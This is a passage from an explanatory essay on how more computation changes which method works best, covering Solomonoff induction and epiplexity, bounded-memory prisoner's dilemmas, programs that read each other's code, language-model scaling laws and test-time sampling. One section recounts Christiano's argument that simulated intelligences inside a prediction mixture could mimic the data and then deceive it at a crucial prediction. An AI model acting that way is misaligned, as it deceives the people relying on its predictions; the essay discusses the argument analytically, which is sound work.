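where P(X) is the probability that the program gives to the data X. The second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part of the data that stays unpredictable. The first term is the *epiplexity*, the amount of structure the observer can find. For a million pseudorandom bits, a polynomial-time observer has a time-bounded entropy of almost a million bits and an epiplexity close to a small constant. To an unlimited observer, the same data contain only 128 bits of randomness.

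An observer with less computing power may also need a longer program. In the Game of Life, a few short rules determine how patterns of cells change on a grid. An observer with unlimited computing power can predict any future pattern by applying the rules. An observer without time to do that does better by learning which objects form, such as "gliders" that travel across the grid, and how they behave when they collide. The limited observer uses a different method, and its program is longer because it contains knowledge about these objects that the unlimited observer doesn't need.

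The theory behind epiplexity is still limited. Assuming that one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. Their theorem does not explain the much faster growth they report in some natural data.

### Could reasoning agents steer the prediction?

More computation might also introduce a fault into Solomonoff induction. In *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?* (2016), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that some of the short programs in the mixture simulate universes in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings might work out that someone elsewhere is using such a mixture to make important decisions. They could then make their universe's output match that person's data exactly until one crucial prediction, where they would give a false answer that served their own purposes.

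The argument depends on such programs having more weight than the true explanation, which Christiano thought plausible. To predict the data from a camera, the true explanation has to specify the laws of physics and where in the universe to find the camera. Suppose the laws take 400 bits and the location 300, for a total of 700. The other universe's laws might also take 400 bits, but its inhabitants can put their output somewhere easy to specify, for perhaps 100 bits. Dividing their efforts among many possible targets might add the equivalent of another 150. Their total would then be 650 bits, which gives them 2^50, or about 10^15, times the weight of the true explanation. These numbers are only an illustration, and slightly different ones could give the true explanation more weight.

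Solomonoff's guarantee still limits the number of such mistakes. If the true explanation takes 700 bits and predicts the data perfectly, the mixture can put 99.9% probability on the wrong bit only about 70 times. But the guarantee counts every mistake equally, and one mistake at the wrong moment could matter more than all the rest, as with the gamble that hides a rare disaster.

This problem would never arise on a small computer. At 10^15 operations per second for each brain, simulating ten billion people for a thousand years takes about 3 × 10^35 operations, not counting the world around them. Colossus 2 would need three million years to run that program. Finding it by running every program of up to 650 bits would take about 10^231 operations, far more than is physically possible in the universe. A program could instead contain a single ready-made reasoner, which would take much less computation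 to run, but the program would need a long description and so would have very little weight.

Predictions can get worse when the method stays the same and only the time allowed for each program increases, just as a chess engine can play worse when it searches deeper.

One of several replies to Christiano's argument is that the beings have a much harder task than it suggests. They have to predict the data as well as the true explanation does, because every bit of extra loss halves their weight. No program can calculate what Solomonoff induction would predict, so they also have to guess who is using it and which predictions matter. This makes precise manipulation less likely, but they might need only a rough idea of both.

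Another reply is that the prediction would not be a mistake. If someone believes that explanations deserve weight in proportion to 2^−ℓ, and most of the weight belongs to universes with manipulative inhabitants, they should expect to be manipulated. This is consistent, but most people would take it as a reason to doubt the weights. Someone who already knows a lot of physics can also start from that knowledge instead of from a bare programming language, and then the true explanation takes far fewer bits to specify.

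A third reply is to penalise slow programs, for example by dividing each program's weight by its running time. Simulating the civilisation for 3 × 10^35 steps would then be equivalent to adding 118 bits to the program's length, more than twice the 50-bit lead in the example. But a true explanation that simulates the whole universe to find one camera would receive at least as large a penalty. The program with the most weight might then be one that predicts the camera's data quickly but only roughly, without simulating a universe.

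## The repeated prisoner's dilemma between players with limited memory

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. But when the same two players meet for 100 rounds, the best strategy depends on how much each can remember.

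### Why unlimited players defect 100 times

Suppose both players know that round 100 is the last. No round follows it, so both defect. Both can foresee this, so they know that nothing they do in round 99 will affect round 100, and they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning, called *backward induction*, extends back to round 1. Each player ends with 100 points, although cooperating throughout would have given each 300.

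An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. If an equilibrium included some cooperation, there would be a last round in which anyone cooperated. A player who cooperated in that round could instead defect from then on, gaining 1 or 2 points in that round and losing nothing later, when both players would have defected anyway. So no equilibrium includes any cooperation.

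This argument assumes that a player can carry out any strategy. A strategy must specify a move after every possible series of the other player's moves, so there are about 2^(2^100) strategies for 100 rounds. That number has about 4 × 10^29 digits. Neyman points out in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that this is more than the number of letters in all the world's books.

### Players with a fixed number of states

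A *finite automaton* is a simple model of a player with limited memory. It has a fixed number of states, and each state specifies a move. After each round, the current state and the other player's move determine the next state. The automaton's size is its number of states.

The strategy *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It needs two states, one for each move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and get 300 points each.

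The best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 99 × 3 + 5 = 302. But an automaton needs 100 states to do this, one for each round. If it were in the same state in rounds 40 and 60, it would behave the same way after both, because tit-for-tat keeps cooperating. It would then defect in round 80 as well as in round 100.

A smaller automaton can do almost as well. One with 50 states can defect in every 50th round. It gains 2 points in round 50, but loses 3 in round 51 when tit-for-tat retaliates. It gains another 2 in round 100, and the game ends before tit-for-tat can retaliate, so the total is 301. No automaton with 49 states or fewer can get more than 300, so two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium if both are limited to the same number of states, from 2 to 49. If exploiting a cooperator earned 4 points instead of 5, they would be in equilibrium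 up to a limit of 99 states.

### Cooperation between players who can count

Cooperative equilibria also exist for automata with more than enough states to count the rounds, a result Neyman announced in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both players have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/k of full cooperation. With k = 10, for example, the players can have as many as T^10 states and still average at least 2.9 points a round.

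In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis extended this result to any number of states that grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. Neyman later showed that only the smaller automaton has to stay below this limit. Russell and Subramanian described the theorem as essentially a bounded-optimality result, with a limit on memory instead of speed.

Constant defection returns when the automata are exponentially large. In a 100-round game, 2^100 − 1 states (about 10^30) are enough to carry out any strategy, so backward induction applies again. The theorems cover behavior as games become longer, and they do not give the number of states that would still allow cooperation in a game of exactly 100 rounds.

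### Using up the memory needed for counting

The proof relies on strategies that force each player to spend its memory on something else. Yue and Mengrui's lecture slides, *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, describe this as an exchange of business cards.

Suppose the game lasts 100,000 rounds. In the first ten, each player makes a random series of moves that serves as its card, one of 1,024 possible cards. The players then repeat a 1,000-round cycle in which they cooperate for 990 rounds and play back each other's cards in the last ten. If either player makes a wrong move, the other defects for the rest of the game. The average payoff is about 2.99 points a round.

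An automaton needs about 1,000 states for each card it might receive, or roughly a million in all. Suppose a million is also its limit. To defect only in the last round, it would have to count to 100,000, which takes about 99,000 extra states even for a single card. It could free that many only by giving up the states for 99 other cards. It would then gain 2 points whenever the one card came up, but lose almost 200,000 whenever one of the other 99 did. It also can't use one card's states to count for another, because it would then play back the wrong card.

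*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that such a pattern collapses when there is noise. In the simplified version, a single misread move would end cooperation for good. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, add that these strategies are too complex to explain why people cooperate. Both objections are convincing if the theorem is meant to describe behaviour, but they do not affect its claim about which equilibria exist.

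A larger memory also helps little in games of pure conflict. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. The player with the smaller automaton can choose a random series of moves and repeat it. To exploit this, the opponent must identify the series, and the number of possible series grows exponentially with their length. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that for large automata, having the square or the cube of the opponent's number of states gives almost no advantage in the long run. But with exponentially more states, the larger automaton can win nearly every round.

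### Paying for computation

Under a cap, players can use any amount of memory up to the limit without penalty. In 1986 Ariel Rubinstein instead penalized each state, so that a player's utility depends on both its points and its number of states. With even a tiny penalty, two tit-for-tat players are no longer in equilibrium. Neither ever uses the state in which it defects, so each does better by dropping that state and always cooperating, but the other player can then exploit it.

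Abreu and Rubinstein studied infinitely repeated games in which players choose automata to maximize their payoffs and prefer smaller automata only to break ties. This preference rules out some of the average payoffs that ordinary players could reach in equilibrium. In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, Hernández and Solan (2014) showed that all of these payoffs become possible again if using more memory lowers a player's payoff and players can choose among automata at random.

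Halpern and Pass allow a charge for any feature of a computation, including its running time. In their opening example, a player sees a random odd number and may say whether it is prime. A correct answer wins $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. The player should always work out the answer if computation is free, but otherwise only when it costs less than $1. Halpern and Pass expect most people to decline once the number is long enough.

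They are right about numbers of moderate length. About one in 35 odd numbers of 100 bits is prime, so answering "composite" without checking would lose about $27 on average. But primes become rarer as numbers get longer. Above about 2,900 bits, fewer than one odd number in 1,002 is prime, and answering "composite" without checking is better than declining. At 10,000 bits, it earns $1.71 on average. A player without the computing power to check should therefore decline at 100 bits and answer at 10,000. A player with enough power should answer in both cases, so at 100 bits the extra power changes what the player should do.

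Halpern and Pass also put a price on memory in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their machines receive the other player's last move as an input, so tit-for-tat needs no memory and costs nothing extra. Points in round m count for δ^m of their face value, where δ is between 0.5 and 1. In a game of N rounds, defecting only in the last one gains 2δ^N, but the machine has to keep track of the round. If using memory costs α, both players using tit-for-tat is an equilibrium whenever N is more than 2 and

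α ≥ 2δ^N.

With δ = 0.95, a memory charge of 0.012 points is enough for 100 rounds, while ten rounds require 1.2 points. If only one player is charged for memory, that player uses tit-for-tat and the other defects in the last round.

A game can also have no equilibrium if computation reduces the players' payoffs. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the penalty for choosing at random is larger than the penalty for always making the same move. Before penalties, some fixed move does at least as well as a random choice against any opponent, so after penalties neither player should choose at random. But if both make fixed moves, at least one of them could do better by switching to another move. Halpern and Pass proved that, for a broad class of games, an equilibrium always exists if there is no extra penalty for randomizing.

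### Programs that read each other's code

Two programs can cooperate even in a single round if each reads the other's code before it moves. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a pair of programs such that neither designer can gain by submitting a different one. In one example, both designers submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The two copies cooperate, and a designer who submits a different program gets at most 1 point. But adding a comment to one copy's code makes both defect, as Critch notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

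A more robust program cooperates if it finds a proof, at most k characters long, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) call this program DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. No opponent can exploit it, as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

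Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% expected both searches to fail.

The reason is a version of *Löb's theorem*, a result in logic from 1955. Let Ψ be the sentence "If this sentence has a short proof, both programs cooperate." Suppose Ψ does have a short proof. Checking that proof gives a second proof, which shows that a short proof of Ψ exists. Combining the two gives a slightly longer proof that both programs cooperate. Each program finds this longer proof and therefore cooperates. So if Ψ has a short proof, both programs cooperate, which is what Ψ states. This argument is therefore a proof of Ψ, and if it is short enough, both programs cooperate.

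Critch worked out how long the search has to be for all these proofs to fit. Let p(k) be the statement that two copies with limit k cooperate. Suppose the proof system can show, for every k, that

if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true.

If f(k) grows faster than log k, and checking a proof takes a number of steps proportional to its length, then p(k) is provable for every k above some threshold. For DUPOC, f(k) is simply k, which grows much faster than log k. The logarithm arises because the proof has to contain the number k, which takes about log k characters to write. The rest of the proof has a fixed length. Raising the limit from a million to a billion therefore makes the proof only slightly longer, but allows a search a thousand times as long. Critch proved that the threshold exists but did not calculate it.

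Even with a limit on proof length, trying every string in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Arbital gives Critch's theorem as an example of a result that needs an unphysically large computer. But the theorem does not depend on the order of the search, so precomputation can again replace an enormous search. Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs start with a ready-made proof, they cooperate within a fraction of a second.

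Critch proved that two different programs with different limits also cooperate, provided that each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and that each allows for longer proofs when the other's code is longer.

Letting programs read each other's code doesn't guarantee cooperation, since two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium. Analysing arbitrary code is also hard in practice. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), the top finishers in a 2013 tournament of programs that could read each other's code ignored their opponents' code.

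### When more computing power leaves both worse off

CUPOD(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", reverses DUPOC's default and defects only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the other program will defect. With a limit of ten characters, no such proof fits, so two copies cooperate and get 3 points each. With a large enough limit, each copy can prove that the other will defect, by the same argument from Löb's theorem, so both defect and get 1 point each. The same increase in computing power raises the score of two copies of DUPOC from 1 point each to 3.

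A designer with a fast computer could still limit CUPOD to proofs of at most ten characters. Two such programs would cooperate, but neither would detect an opponent that always defects, so they would not be in equilibrium. CUPOD is less aggressive than DUPOC because it never exploits an opponent, yet only DUPOC cooperates with its own copy when both copies can search for long proofs.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled what happens when the two designs meet, with a proof in Lean that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the limit. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns DUPOC into CUPOD and turns any proof in their system into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. DUPOC is never exploited, so it must be the one that defects. Some other pairings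 remain open because one program has to prove, within its limit, that another program's equally long search will fail, and nobody knows whether such proofs are short enough.

With automata, extra memory can harm both players even if both designers choose as well as possible. These are the scores for 100 rounds:

| Memory | First player | Second player | What they play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have 40 states | 300 | 300 | tit-for-tat |
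| First unlimited, second has 40 states | 302 | 297 | tit-for-tat, but the first defects in round 100 |
| Both unlimited | 100 | 100 | constant defection |

The first two rows show cooperative equilibria, but constant defection is also an equilibrium in both. In the last row, constant defection is the only possible outcome.

Extra computing power can't hurt a lone solver, who can leave it unused, but it can hurt a player in a game, because the opponent responds to what that player could do. An unlimited player can still play tit-for-tat, but it would gain by defecting in round 100, the last round. An unlimited opponent knows this and will defect in round 99. An upgrade can hurt the player who gets it only if the opponent knows about it, because otherwise the opponent's strategy stays the same. If the first player is already unlimited, the second scores 297 points with 40 states, provided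 the first player knows about the limit, but only 100 with unlimited memory.

### Is the number of states the right measure?

An automaton needs 100 states to count 100 rounds, but a computer can store the count in 7 bits. Recording every move the other player makes in those rounds takes about 10^30 states, or 100 bits. If the number of states is "less than exponential in the number of rounds", the number of bits is a small fraction of the number of rounds. A laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory could record every move in a game of almost 70 billion rounds. Neyman's theorem therefore gives no reason to expect cooperation between ordinary computers in games of any realistic length.

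The results also depend on how a model measures complexity. In Rubinstein's model, a small penalty for complexity destroys cooperation because tit-for-tat has two states, whereas in Halpern and Pass's model it protects cooperation because tit-for-tat needs no memory. In the simulations of *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information* (1996), cooperation broke down when larger machines were penalized, but survived when machines were penalized for changing state often. *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) finds that automata and perceptrons, which are simple neural networks, can each carry out strategies that the other cannot. None of these models penalizes players for the computation needed to choose a machine, which may be the hardest part.

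### Other reasons to cooperate

Limited memory cannot fully explain why people cooperate, because they also cooperate when there is nothing to remember. Yue and Mengrui describe an experiment by Menusch Khadjavi and Andreas Lange with female students and inmates of a women's prison in Lower Saxony. When both players chose at the same time, the prisoners cooperated more often than the students.

*Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) shows that uncertainty about the other player's options, motives or behaviour can also explain cooperation, even when memory is unlimited. Suppose a player thinks that the opponent probably always defects but might be using tit-for-tat. Cooperating in the first round loses 1 point if the opponent always defects. If the opponent is using tit-for-tat, the player can go on cooperating until the last round and get 302 points, compared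 with 104 for constant defection. Cooperating in the first round therefore gives a higher expected score if the chance of tit-for-tat is more than 1 in 199.

The best-known evidence for tit-for-tat comes from computer tournaments. In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod had 14 strategies play one another, and tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won. In *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar argues that cooperation did well in Axelrod's later evolutionary simulation because the set of strategies was restricted. In Nachbar's own simulations, partial cooperation could flourish for long periods, but other strategies eventually exploited cooperation and wiped it out.

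Halpern and Pass suggest testing whether memory affects how people play by showing players how many rounds remain. This should make players defect more often near the end if they cooperate because keeping count is a burden, but it should make little difference if they cooperate because they are unsure about the other player.

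## Training and running language models

Language models also predict sequences, but their developers work with real computers and with computing budgets that have grown about fivefold a year. A model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first use computation for *training*, which adjusts the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its predictions, until it predicts a large body of text well. The model then uses more computation each time it answers a question. A larger computing budget can change which method is best at either stage.

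The usual score for training is the same kind of *loss* as in Solomonoff's guarantee, but averaged over tokens and with natural logarithms (ln(1/p) instead of log₂(1/p)). A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 200, and a loss of 4.4 to about 1 in 80. The loss can't reach zero with any amount of computing power, because text is partly unpredictable.

### What a better training method is worth

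When developers replace training method A with method A′, the *compute-equivalent gain* is the function f(C) for which A′ does as well with a budget of C/f(C) as A does with C. If f(10^18) = 20, for example, A′ needs only 5 × 10^16 FLOPs to match what A achieves with 10^18. Some methods have the same gain at every budget, while the gain of *scale-dependent* methods changes with the budget.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which improvements were responsible. They took a small modern model, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes, such as a different way of marking word order, reduced the computation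 needed by less than a factor of 2. All the changes together, including the switch from an older type of network, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 at this scale, compared with the 21.7 that multiplying the separate gains would give.

The older type of network was the *LSTM*, which reads a text in order and carries forward a summary of fixed size. A *transformer*, the design that replaced it after 2017, can look back directly at earlier tokens. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size on the same web text. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation as transformers to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The fitted curves were

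transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067),

where 1.9 is the estimated loss from unpredictability in the text. Each tenfold increase in budget removes 19% of the remaining loss for a transformer but only 14% for an LSTM. Extended to the budgets of 2017, the curves give the transformer an advantage of about 77 times.

Most other changes gave about the same gain at every level of computing power. Transformers without four of the features that researchers added after 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093. Changing the optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters) hardly affected the exponent either.

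An efficiency gain that grows with computing power can be mistaken for a series of new ideas. If developers keep training the same modern design with more and more computing power, its efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but does not rise relative to an ordinary transformer.

A method's advantage can depend on scale even when the best method stays the same. The two fitted curves cross at roughly 10^13 FLOPs, a thousandth of the smallest budget used in the fit, so the transformer was better at every budget that Gundlach and colleagues measured, and its lead grew with the budget.

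### Can small models predict large ones?

For a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, Gundlach and colleagues calculate a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. The switch to transformers and a later correction to model sizes account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. At a budget of 10^16 FLOPs, the total gain might be only 20-fold, which is less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

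These figures have changed between versions of the paper. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quotes an earlier version in which the transformer's advantage was about 6 and 28 times in the experiments and 91 times at 2017 budgets. In the version Gundlach and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, the total gain was 6,930 times, about twice the latest figure.

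The direction of the result is much more reliable than its size. The experiments stopped several powers of ten short of 2023 computing budgets, so a small error in the exponents becomes a large error in the total. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the loss at 10^16 FLOPs held fixed, the total would range from 485 to 35,860 times. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers but very little time on large LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

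Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, accepts that the transformer's lead grows with scale but notes that the study leaves out methods for handling long texts and most improvements in data. These could explain part of the factor of 6.5 that the study's latest version leaves unexplained. Byrnes also compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, which reaches similar scores on reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, a 600-fold saving. Byrnes roughly guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, more efficient use of the hardware 2.5 and better data 8. If this is roughly right, progress at a modest scale has been substantial, but a study that trains every model on the same text would miss much of it.

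### How large a model, and how much text?

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOPs, so a fixed budget can pay for a larger model or for more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra budget on size, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at about the same rate, a result named after their model Chinchilla. Their formula for the loss is

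L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as the model is trained on more text. The table compares Kaplan's split with the one that minimises this formula. The last column shows how many times as much compute Kaplan's split uses as the minimum needed to reach the same loss.

| Budget in FLOPs | Kaplan's split | Best split under the formula | Relative cost of Kaplan's split |
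|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion parameters, 12 billion tokens | 0.65 billion parameters, 26 billion tokens | 1.2 |
| 10^22 | 41 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 5.2 billion parameters, 320 billion tokens | 3.4 |
| 10^24 | 1.2 trillion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 41 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens | 18 |

Many developers use a simpler rule of 20 tokens per parameter at every budget. At 10^24 FLOPs, the formula gives 98 tokens per parameter, but the simpler rule takes only about 20% more computation.

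Later work traced Kaplan's error partly to using small models and leaving some parameters out of the count. Byrnes suggests that the error lasted two years because it mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. Switching rules changes only two numbers in the training code, so this is a change of quantity. But the two numbers have to grow at the right rates, and a mistake that wastes most of the budget at 10^24 FLOPs is hard to detect in experiments at 10^20.

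### Models that use only some of their parameters

An ordinary, or *dense*, transformer uses all its parameters for every token. A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. It can therefore have many more parameters than it uses for any one token.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models to measure how much computation mixture-of-experts models save compared with dense ones. They found that the saving grows with the training budget and predicted that a well-designed mixture-of-experts model would be more than seven times as efficient as a dense one at 10^22 FLOPs. To test this, they trained a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, on a trillion tokens each. The mixture-of-experts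 model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the computation.

The best way to split the computing budget between computation per token and amount of training text also changes. According to the formulas of Tian and colleagues, the best mixture-of-experts model at 10^22 FLOPs does about 44% less computation per token than the best dense model and is trained on about 80% more text.

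Researchers disagree about whether the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues treated it as a constant factor of 2. Forethought considers that too low, citing the measurements by Tian and colleagues and another study with an even larger estimate. However, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives a theory in which loss falls at the same rate with the number of parameters in use as it does in dense models, and adding experts mainly changes the constant factors. A slowly growing advantage and a constant one look similar over a few powers of ten, so the measurements don't rule out an advantage that levels off at larger budgets.

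Counting only operations overstates the advantage of mixture-of-experts models because it ignores memory. The model with 17.5 billion parameters needs nearly three times as much memory to store them as the dense model it is compared with. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) proposes choosing the model, the amount of training text and the arrangement of chips together, because adding experts lowers the loss at a fixed number of operations but takes up more memory. Two developers who can run the same number of operations may therefore need different designs if one has less memory.

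### When filtering stops helping

Developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and usually discard most of it. One standard set of filters keeps about 1%. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether filtering still helps when computation is plentiful. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. They trained models of different sizes on the full sample and on each filtered version, repeating the text when it ran out. The unfiltered text gave the worst results when computation was most limited, but the best when it was most plentiful and the model had at least 330 million parameters.

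The best choice of training text changes within the measured range of compute, whereas the transformer's lead keeps growing. A developer with little compute can't use all the text and does better to train on only the best part. With much more compute, the developer soon runs out of filtered text and has to repeat it, while the unfiltered text still contains material the model hasn't seen.

Larger models also tolerate low-quality training data better. When Mohri and colleagues added documents whose words were in random order, a model with 15 million parameters got worse, but one with 330 million eventually did better with them than without them. The exception was when the scrambled text was eight times as large as the original sample, though the larger model was still improving when training stopped. Scrambled text still shows which words tend to appear together, such as "Paris" and "France".

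The compute at the crossover rises steeply with the amount of text. For unfiltered text to beat a standard filter, a model with a billion parameters had to read a sample of 670 million tokens once, a sample of 2 billion about three times, and a sample of 10 billion about ten times. For a collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project a crossover near 10^30 FLOPs. That is 2,000 times the largest known training run, or about 11 years of Colossus 2 running at its peak rate.

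This projection extrapolates far beyond the evidence, since the full collection is 24,000 times as large as the biggest sample. The experiments also used only dense models, with no training after the text prediction stage. False statements in the training data are a separate problem, because a model trained often enough on the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France will probably learn it, however large the model is. A brief search of Common Crawl found few such errors. In four exam subjects, documents that supported a correct answer were at least ten times as common as those that contradicted it.

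The method that does best in small experiments can therefore be the wrong one for a large compute budget, and some methods that look bad today may be good ones that nobody has tried at sufficient scale. Forethought compares this to a series of pools of ideas, each worth exploring only once compute budgets reach a certain size.

### A trillion times more computation

What might be in the later pools? Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, imagined that computers had suddenly become a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory to match ("OOM" means order of magnitude, a factor of ten). A project that used 10^23 FLOPs in reality could then use 10^35. Colossus 2 would need more than a million years for that much computation, and an Earth-sized molecular computer less than a minute. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who works on AI forecasting, described five things that experts might build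 with the ideas of 2020:

- *OmegaStar* is a game-playing neural network the size of a human brain. It learns 30,000 video games and also reads the internet.
- *Amp(GPT-7)* is a language model with 10^17 parameters. Many copies divide tasks among themselves like the staff of a large organisation, and its builders breed the most successful of 50,000 such organisations for 50,000 generations.
- *Crystal Nights* reruns evolution on a simulated planet until intelligent creatures appear.
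- *Skunkworks* breeds engineering designs, testing them in more detailed simulations that use a million times as much computation as engineers' existing ones.
- *Neuromorph* simulates a human brain neuron by neuron, starting from an imperfect scan, and tries many variations until one behaves intelligently.

OmegaStar mostly differs in scale, but the others depend on kinds of search that need far more computation than real computers can provide. Kokotajlo estimates that simulating a brain takes about 10^17 FLOPs per second, or up to 10^25 FLOPs for a simulated year, so 10^35 FLOPs would be enough for 10 billion such years. Rerunning evolution would take about 10^41 FLOPs, according to an estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. To do it with 10^35, the builders would have to be a million times as efficient as nature, for instance by starting with large-brained animals and selecting directly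 for intelligence.

Kokotajlo thought it 90% likely that this scenario would lead to AI that changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. This estimate is a judgement, and the essay has no evidence of how capable an organisation of language models would be after 50,000 generations, or after ten. The list also doesn't establish which of the designs made possible by 10^35 FLOPs would be best. A commenter on the essay said that, for a given amount of computation, there may be an easier way to get the same result. Developers already build a modest version of the second design, using language models as agents that break tasks into parts and call other programs, although the largest known training run used only about a 200-millionth of 10^35 FLOPs.

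### Trying the same question many times

Extra computation can improve a model's answers even after training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to models that reason at length before answering was worth as much as ten times the training computation. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between extending one line of reasoning, sampling many complete answers, and searching over partial answers.

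Sampling complete answers is the easiest to analyse. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of N tries succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Number of tries | 1% chance per try | 50% chance per try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | almost 100% |

To have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, the model needs 5 tries at the easier question and 299 at the harder one. This difference is lost when the success rates are averaged. If half the questions in a test are of each kind, the average success rate per try is 25.5%. Applying the formula to that average gives 95% success after ten tries, but the actual figure is 55%.

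The formula counts a question as solved if any of the answers is right, so something has to pick out the right one. For a computer program, running tests may do this. A checker that makes mistakes limits the benefit of producing more answers. Suppose the model is right once in 10,000 tries, and the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. However many answers the model produces, only about 1% of those that pass will be right. If the checker instead gives scores and the highest-scoring answer is chosen, producing more answers can eventually favour wrong answers with mistakenly high scores over right ones.

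Without a checker, the model can generate several answers and return the most common one. This kind of voting raises accuracy on questions where the model's most likely answer is right, but lowers it on the rest. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the other half. One answer per question gives 67.5% accuracy, and a vote among five gives 70%. A vote among 101 gives only 58%, and accuracy falls towards 50% as more votes are added, because the vote becomes almost certain to be wrong on the harder half.

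Choosing among answers also takes computation. Some methods compare every answer with every other, so 1,000 answers require about 500,000 comparisons. With that many answers, using extra computation to choose better may help more than using it to generate more answers.

### Reasoning longer, and searching over beginnings

A model that reasons in a single long chain can build on its earlier steps and correct them. But each token depends on the ones before it, so a longer chain takes more time however many processors are available. With enough processors, a model can generate a hundred independent answers in the time the longest one takes. A single chain can also continue for a long time after an early mistake.

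Search over partial answers tries to avoid that waste by scoring unfinished answers, dropping the weak ones and extending the others. The simplest version, *beam search*, keeps a fixed number of the most probable beginnings. Like the selective search in chess programs, it can miss a good answer that starts badly.

In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues found that the best use of extra computation depends on how difficult the question is. Short reasoning was enough for easy questions, while harder ones needed more, and dividing computation this way could improve results more than using a larger model. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with eight newer models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. No strategy was best for every model and difficulty. This is how often answers with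 short and long reasoning were right for two of the models:

| Model | Easy questions, short | Easy questions, long | Hard questions, short | Hard questions, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 72% | 61% | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 63% | 22% | 45% |

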